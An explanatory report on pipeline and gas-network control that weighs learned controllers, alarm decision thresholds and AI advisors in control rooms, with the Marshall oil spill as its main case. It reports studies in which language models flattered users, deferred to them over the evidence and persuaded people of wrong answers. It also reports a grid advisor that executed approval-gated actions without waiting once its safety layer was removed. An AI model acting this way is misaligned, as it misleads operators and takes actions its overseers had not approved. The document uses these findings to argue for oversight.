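The trials in commercial buildings give the best evidence that a learned controller can cope with a bad sensor. Luo and colleagues compared their program with ordinary rules from Trane, the company that supplied the building controls. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The program used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept temperatures and flows within the required limits most of the time,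 about as often as the ordinary rules did.

Some of the temperature sensors had drifted out of calibration. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be about the same temperature as the water in the pipe it feeds, but the sensors at those two points often disagreed. The readings also jumped when somebody recalibrated the chillers' sensors. Luo and colleagues report that the program learned to compensate for some miscalibration. A hand-written rule would have kept using the wrong temperature until somebody corrected the sensor or the rule.

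This supports the case for learning, but only when a sensor's error is steady or changes slowly. A program can learn to subtract two from a sensor that reads two degrees too high, because the sensor still follows the real temperature, but a gauge on an abandoned main has no fixed error to subtract. The program retrained once a day, which is fast enough for drift but far too slow for a main that empties in minutes. The trials also did not measure how much the compensation helped by itself, because the researchers did not have time to run different versions side by side for long enough to allow for the weather.

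SGN's fault-detection trial comes closer to the problem at Winthrop Avenue. The software learns how about 100 sites normally behave and looks for deviations. SGN reports that in one case it detected early signs of equipment failure about two weeks before traditional monitoring would have. SGN also reports that it found a wrongly configured stream, one of the parallel lines of equipment in a regulator station, which could have made the network less resilient. The second finding is encouraging because a wrong configuration, like a sensing line on the wrong main, can cause trouble even when no part is broken.

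Two successes are not enough to calculate a detection rate. SGN would also need to report how many faults the software missed and how many false alarms it raised. An early warning also depends on the fault leaving some trace. The fault at Winthrop Avenue left no trace before the cut, so learned detection might have warned operators some minutes before the SCADA alarms did, but it could not have given two weeks' notice.

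Neither the building trials nor SGN's two examples show how a learned controller responds to a plausible reading from the wrong place. The drifting sensors in the buildings were still on the right pipes, and the gas software was used to find faults, not to control a valve using readings from a severed gauge. The evidence so far shows that learning can correct a gradual error and reveal some unexpected faults, but it does not settle the main dispute.

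### A test that would settle the dispute

A fair test would run four controllers on the same simulated gas district and then cut off a main. The first would be an ordinary regulator, the second a hand-written program that stops opening the valve when its gauges disagree, the third a learned controller trained only on normal operation, and the fourth a learned controller trained with a variety of sensor faults. The last three should have the same gauges, because otherwise a learned controller might do better only because it had more information.

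The fourth controller could be trained on readings that freeze, drift or drop to zero, but the examiners would save readings from the wrong pipe for the test. In some runs, the gauge would be on a main that starts at normal pressure and slowly empties, as in Lawrence. In others, it would be on a live main in a neighbouring district, with its own morning and evening peaks. That reading would look normal indefinitely, so the only ways to detect the fault would be to compare the reading with other gauges or check whether it responds when the valve moves.

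The main result would be the highest pressure any customer received, and the limit might be 24 inches of water column. A controller would need to pass about 3,000 varied runs in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000. The examiners would also have to count needless interventions during normal operation, since a controller could pass every run by shutting off the gas at the slightest disagreement.

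SGN could start by feeding pressures it has already recorded to a copy of its program that is not connected to any valve. It could replace one gauge's readings with those from another district and see what set points the copy produces. This would show only the program's first response, because the recorded pressures would not change with the new set points. Testing later responses would require a simulation, followed by a trial on a closed test network where an engineer can isolate a sensing line without endangering anyone.

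If the learned controllers open the valve where the hand-written program stops, the precedent of the spring and diaphragm applies to them too. If the fourth controller stays within the limit more often than the hand-written program on a fault that was not in its training, learning has overcome at least part of the weakness. If the two do equally well, the benefit comes from the extra gauges, and a gas company would have good reason to choose the simpler program.

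## Who judges best when the signals conflict

A leak alarm is evidence of a leak, but it doesn't settle whether to stop the pumps. A control-room operator can make that decision, a fixed rule can trigger it, or an AI advisor can interpret the alarm and leave the operator to act. To compare these options, it helps to work out what the right decision at Marshall would have been, given the evidence the staff had. That depends on the chance of a leak and how high that chance must be to justify stopping the pumps.

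### The chance of a leak at Marshall

Bayes' rule shows how to combine past experience with the details of a new case. For two rival explanations it is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are how common leaks are compared with column separations. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the details appear with a leak than with a column separation.

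One of the Marshall analysts told the NTSB that in a typical 12-hour shift, three of five calls about leak alarms were due to column separation. If the same share holds for the alarms themselves, column separation causes 600 of every 1,000. We assume that a rupture causes one. If we leave out the other harmless causes, as the supervisor did when he gave the staff two choices, the odds of a rupture are 1 to 600, a chance of about 0.17%.

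But the analyst's figure covered all the lines he dealt with, including lines over hills, where column separation is common. In the three Line 6B alarms that staff had attributed to column separation, the software placed the vapour at the Marysville terminal, well past Marshall. Between Marshall and the next pump station, the ground rises by only about 30 feet overall. Suppose that 1 in 100 column separations happens on ground this flat, but half of all ruptures do, because a crack can open at any height. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.01, or 50, which raises the odds of a rupture from 1 in 600 to 1 in 12.

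| Evidence the staff could have used | Odds of a leak to column separation | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A leak alarm on any line | 1 to 600 | 0.17% |
| Flat ground, if 10% of column separations happen there | 1 to 120 | 0.8% |
| Flat ground, if 1% do | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
| The same, with 82% of the oil missing after an hour | 20 to 12 | 63% |

The last row assumes that a large rupture almost always leaves such a shortfall, and that 1 in 20 column separations do. It also assumes that flat ground doesn't change the chance of a shortfall once the cause is known.

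The alarm records alone would not justify the third row. Even if half of the line's column separations happened near Marshall, there would be a one in eight chance that three in a row all happened elsewhere. The terrain is stronger evidence, because it gives a physical reason to expect few column separations near Marshall. In the staff's favour, column separations are more common when a line is starting or stopping, as Line 6B was. If that doubled their number, it would halve the odds of a leak in every row.

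### Why "valid or false?" was the wrong question

Let *q* be the chance of a leak, *S* the cost of a needless stop and *M* the extra damage from pumping on through a real leak. Stopping is the cheaper choice on average when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*S*, which means when

*q > S/(S + M)*

If, for illustration, a missed leak costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Using the $767 million cleanup and the $1 million assumed earlier for a false stop, the ratio would be 767 and the threshold 0.13%, although stopping in time would not have saved the whole $767 million.

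With a 1% threshold, pumping is the better choice in the first two rows of the table and stopping is better in the last two. Sensible people could therefore have disagreed about what to do when the first alarm of the morning came in. After an hour of pumping, with most of the oil missing, the case for stopping no longer depended on precise estimates.

The shift lead then asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid or invalid, and the analyst called it false. In the third row, column separation is 12 times as likely as a leak, so "false" is the better guess, but the operator should still stop the pipeline. A yes-or-no answer depends on whether a leak is more than 50% likely, but the threshold for stopping should be near 1%, because missing a leak is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

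The analyst's reason was that the software was unreliable during column separation. But even if it raised alarms just as often without a leak as with one, so that the likelihood ratio was 1, an alarm would not be evidence that the pipe was sound. The chance of a leak would still be whatever it was given the pressures and the missing oil.

Judging an alarm to be false also removed a safeguard on restarting the line. According to the NTSB, Enbridge's procedures required a supervisor or regional manager to approve a restart after a valid alarm, but required no approval after a false one.

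### How leaks come to light

The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005), the study of 13 accidents mentioned earlier, also drew on visits to 12 companies, interviews with 69 people and a survey of control centres, 87% of which replied.

The NTSB's letter about the study gives figures for 28 pipeline systems that had leaked more than 50,000 gallons. Sixteen had leak-detection software, which detected the leak first in six cases. People outside the company were the first to notice the leak on two of those 16 systems and on five of the 12 without software. The sample is small, but software seems to reduce the reliance on outsiders to notice leaks.

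Quick detection did not always lead to a quick decision. Near Winchester, Kentucky, in 2000, the software detected a leak within a minute, but the staff took two hours to shut the line down. Near Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996, the operator misread the key alarm, which came between two others, 11 seconds after the first and 4 seconds before the second. When the same kind of alarm appeared by itself an hour later, he understood it and acted.

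More recent figures come from Concawe, the European oil refiners' research body, whose 2026 report covers spills since 1971. Third parties were the first to notice 51% of leaks from underground pipelines, and automatic leak detection found 15%. The automatic share was 24% over the last ten years. It rose towards 30% until 2016 and has since fallen, which Concawe attributes to smaller leaks. In the United States, InsideClimate News' *Few Oil Pipeline Spills Detected by Much-Touted Technology* found that remote sensors detected 5% of spills between 2002 and July 2012, and the public reported 22%.

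These percentages show who noticed the leaks first, not the chance that software will catch a given leak. An excavator driver who punctures a pipe knows at once, and many of the leaks were too small for a flow comparison to detect or happened on lines that had no software. The percentages still show that a control room should take a stranger's call seriously and should not treat the absence of calls as proof that there is no leak, as Enbridge's regional manager did.

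### False alarms and the operators who stop listening

Oil & Gas Journal's *Including false positives boosts PLDS performance efficiencies* explains why leak detection software has to raise some false alarms and miss some real leaks when a company uses it to find leaks about as small as the errors in its meters. If the company sets it to detect only much larger leaks, nearly every alarm is real.

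The recent false-alarm rates come from companies with products to sell. Pipewise, a Canadian vendor, compared its software with the existing system on one pipeline. During 322 transient events (disturbances such as starts and stops), the existing system raised 23 false alarms and Pipewise's software raised one.

Suppose a leak begins during 1 in 10,000 such events and either system catches 90% of leaks. Over 10,000 events, the old system raises about 714 false alarms for 0.9 true ones, so an alarm has about a 0.13% chance of being real. The new system raises about 31 false alarms, which makes the chance 2.8%. At a cost ratio of 100, the operator should investigate the old system's alarms before stopping but stop at once for the new system's.

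However, one false alarm in 322 events is weak evidence. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.7%, which would bring the chance back down to about 0.5%. Pipes can also burst during disturbances, as the Marshall pipe did during a shutdown, so software that suppresses alarms at those times may suppress a real one.

Operators learn from experience how likely an alarm is to be real. Emerson's *Accurate Alarms for UpStream Pipeline Leak Detection* describes an oil and gas producer whose field staff received about 40 alarms a month, very few of them real, and began ignoring them. The company in the Gramercy accident had 150 to 200 leak alarms a day. After a review that the NTSB had recommended, it cut the number to 60 a day, which is still one every 24 minutes. In the NTSB's survey, 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing their alarms.

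Operators who ignore such alarms are almost always right, so they are not simply careless. But an operator who has seen only harmless alarms has no experience with alarms caused by a real problem. Few of the Enbridge staff involved at Marshall had ever dealt with a rupture.

The American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak-detection programmes is meant to help companies sort alarms in advance. According to Atmos International, another vendor, a company may put some alarms in a category that allows analysis before the pipeline is shut down, including alarms that coincide with a start-up, a shutdown or a change in flow. All the Marshall leak alarms would have qualified. The category is reasonable because most alarms at those times are harmless, but those are also the times when the pressure in an old pipe is changing.

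### The analyst as an early AI advisor

The Marshall analysts explained data that the others could not easily interpret, a job that a pipeline company might now give to a language model. One operator and one shift lead told the NTSB that they were unfamiliar with the leak software's displays and had no training in using it, so they could not check the analysts' explanations.

Under Enbridge's flowchart, the analyst was supposed to warn that the software was unreliable and add that the decision to start the line was the operator's. By the second restart, this message had become the single word "false". The analyst later said it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak. It seems he thought he was assessing only the software, while his colleagues thought he was telling them whether the pipe was leaking.

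The NTSB concluded that he had become the team's leader in practice, although he had no authority to lead it. It compared this with two other accidents. In Detroit in 1990, an airline captain just back from a long absence relied on his first officer to navigate in poor visibility, and the first officer guided them onto an active runway, where another aircraft hit them. In Alaska in 2007, a ship's officer on his first watch left the navigation to a helmsman who had been aboard for 17 months, and the helmsman steered the ship onto rocks. An AI advisor could gain the same influence without formal authority by seeming to know more than the person in charge.

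Enbridge later instructed analysts to report only whether an alarm is valid. This prevents an analyst from talking people into a wrong explanation, but it also leaves out reasoning that someone else might have questioned.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research that found people skip checks more often when they have a lot to attend to. It cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, mostly of systems that advise doctors, and a 2022 review by Passi and Vorvoreanu of about 60 studies of over-reliance on AI. It adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

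*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a bad advisor over time. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the language model advisor to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

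Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned which model to trust. The model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. In another of the experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

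The first experiment tested 123 undergraduates on puzzles, and a trained operator should be harder to mislead about a pipeline. But operators have a problem that the students did not. In the Marshall example, an advisor that labeled every alarm "column separation" would be right 600 times out of 601, and prompt feedback would teach the operator to trust it even though it could never detect a leak. Jones and colleagues found that models that had answered four questions correctly were still persuasive when they argued for a wrong answer on the fifth. A good record on harmless alarms is therefore a poor reason to believe an advisor during a rupture. The company has to test the advisor on leaks, which in practice must be simulated.

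People can also trust a machine too little. Jones and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on this tendency, called "algorithm aversion". The staff at Marshall gave too little weight to the leak software and too much to the person who interpreted it.

Adding a person to a good system does not reliably improve it. A review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), summarised in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), found that on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is correct.

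### Language models that diagnose faults

Kim's own experiments come closest to the Marshall analyst's task, because they test whether a language model can weigh a specialised tool's diagnosis against other evidence. The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each diagnosed 150 simulated runs, choosing among six classes. Each model first saw only the process data, and later the same data along with a diagnosis from a small statistical program trained on other runs.

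| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models shown the tool's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| The tool alone | 83.33% |
| A perfect choice between the models' first answer and the tool's | 92.76% |

The tool helped the models, but always following the tool would have produced better results than the models achieved with its help. In 295 of the 1,050 diagnoses, the model was wrong at first and the tool was right, and the models failed to accept the correction in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where only the model was right, they adopted the tool's mistake 15 times. So they erred mostly by trusting the tool too little, as the staff at Marshall did with the leak software.

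The prompt's wording may be part of the explanation, since it described the tool's diagnosis as prior information and not as physical evidence. But the models still did worse than the tool when Kim explicitly told them to decide between the two sources, and when Kim used a different tool. More reasoning effort did not clearly help. Kim had deliberately chosen a tool that made enough mistakes to study. The six classes were equally common, so the test did not measure how models handle a fault as rare as a rupture.

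A worse danger in a control room is that the model will agree with whoever is asking. Kim cites Perez and colleagues (2023) and Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that AI assistants tend to adopt a user's stated preference and sometimes admit to mistakes they did not make. Li and colleagues (2025) found that models can favour a user's claim over evidence retrieved from a database. At Marshall, such a model could have favoured the shift lead's belief in column separation over the flow meter readings.

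However, Kumar and Chopra (2026), also in Kim's review, found that models complied more with a claim from a verified source than with the same claim from a user, and complied more as the source's stated authority increased. A model might therefore give the flow meters more weight if the company labels them as authoritative, but it might also agree with a supervisor because of the supervisor's rank.

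Tests designed for control rooms have so far concentrated on the software. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an advisor for electricity grid operators. Its language model can only choose among approved analysis programs, and a separate layer of software blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. In 590 runs, the model completed 93.7% of its tasks. The layer's rules held in all 1,416 runs of another test with four models. When the researchers removed the layer, the model carried out all 45 of the actions that required approval without waiting for it, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers.

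These results are good evidence for keeping the restart lock separate from the advisor, but they do not measure whether operators make better decisions with the advisor than without it.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports a case study in which a language model flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, and warned the operators. A simple range check would also catch a negative flow. At Marshall, by contrast, the readings were all physically possible, and the difficulty was deciding which explanation fitted them.

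Evidence from working crews is still scarce. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models that advise industrial plants, warns that a passing result proves nothing about automation bias or alarm fatigue, which need studies with real operators. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which presents a support agent for nuclear control rooms, lists simulator trials with active crews as future work.

### What an advisor should put on the screen

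The experiments give more support to an advisor that helps people check than to one that tells them what to think. For the Marshall alarm, it could have shown something like this:

| Check | If it is column separation | If it is a rupture | Oil pumped to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pressure at Marshall during the shutdown | Gradual fall as the line drains | Sudden drop | None |
| Call to local emergency services | No unusual reports | Reports of a smell of oil | None |
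| Visit to the pipeline | Dry ground | Oil | None |
| Pressure after refilling | Recovers once the pocket is full | Stays near zero | Up to the known volume of the pocket |

The order of the checks matters because the last one adds to the spill if the pipeline has ruptured. The staff at Marshall went straight to it. The first check would have taken minutes, and an operator on the next shift eventually made it. The second would have revealed that residents had been reporting a smell since the previous evening.

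An engineer could write this table in advance for one well-known alarm, without a language model. A model could be more useful when the alarm is unfamiliar or several things have gone wrong together, as on the San Pedro Bay line in 2021. It could also search the old alarm records and show that none of the earlier column separations had been near Marshall.

The advisor should give the chance of a leak as a range, next to the threshold at which the company has decided to stop. Someone relaying "Between 1% and 10%, and we stop at 1%" to a supervisor will find it harder to reduce the message to "false." The company has to choose the threshold beforehand, because somebody with a delivery schedule to meet will be tempted to raise it.

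A fixed display is probably safer than a conversation. Jones and colleagues found that talking with a language model changed people's minds considerably more than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. An operator may still need to ask questions, but the list of rival explanations should stay on screen throughout.

The model should also give its first answer before it learns what the staff believe, and the system should keep that answer visible to everyone. If the model later adopts the shift lead's view, the operator can ask what new evidence changed its answer. The model should see the actual pressures and flows, too. In one of Kim's tests, on faulty bearings, models were less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after bad advice when they had physical evidence suited to the task.

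Finally, the operator should see the leak software's result directly as well as through the advisor, so that any disagreement between the two is visible. In Kim's main test, when only the software or the advisor was right, it was the software three times out of four. An advisor that sits between the software and the operator can therefore hide a correct alarm.

These designs are based on experiments with students, simulated plants and bearings. Rival explanations would probably help a pipeline crew, but a busy operator might read only the first one listed.

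### A trial with working crews

To settle the matter, researchers would put working crews in a pipeline simulator. Each crew should include an operator, a shift lead and someone in the analyst's role, because the failure at Marshall was a team failure. One group of crews would use today's displays and procedures. A second group would also have an AI advisor that names the most likely cause, and a third would have an advisor that shows the rival explanations, how likely each one is, and the checks to run. The researchers would also run an automatic shutdown rule on the same events without a crew, and record what the advisor would have done by itself.

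*Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a similar arrangement for a simulated formaldehyde plant. It split 92 volunteers into four equal groups with different levels of support, and one group had an AI decision aid. The volunteers were trained in chemical engineering but averaged 25 years old, and a crew with decades of experience might use the aid quite differently.

Each crew would work through several ordinary shifts of mostly harmless alarms, long enough to form habits. The crew would then face either a rupture during a start-up or a real column separation that begins with the same alarms. In half of the sessions, a colleague working for the researchers would suggest the wrong cause early. The advisor would also have to be wrong in some sessions, or the trial could not detect blind trust.

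The score has to account for how rare leaks are. Suppose crews without an advisor miss half of the ruptures and stop needlessly for 0.5% of harmless alarms, crews shown rival explanations miss a quarter and stop for 2%, and the automatic rule misses none but stops for 30%. If one alarm in 1,000 is a rupture and a missed rupture is as bad as 100 needless stops, the total harm per 1,000 alarms equals about 55, 45 and 300 needless stops, respectively. If a missed rupture is as bad as 1,000 stops, the totals are about 505, 270 and 300, and at 10,000 the automatic rule does by far the least harm. The researchers should therefore publish results for a range of these ratios, because the best judge for a line through a wetland may not be the best for one through a desert.

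If rival explanations cut the share of crews that restart a ruptured line from 50% to 25%, a trial would need about 58 crews in each of its three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 23 in each, the chance is only about 40%. One company is unlikely to have the 174 crews needed, but two crews from each of the 91 control centres that answered the NTSB's 2005 survey question about simulators would be enough. Only 23 of those centres had a simulator at the time, so many of the crews would have to travel.
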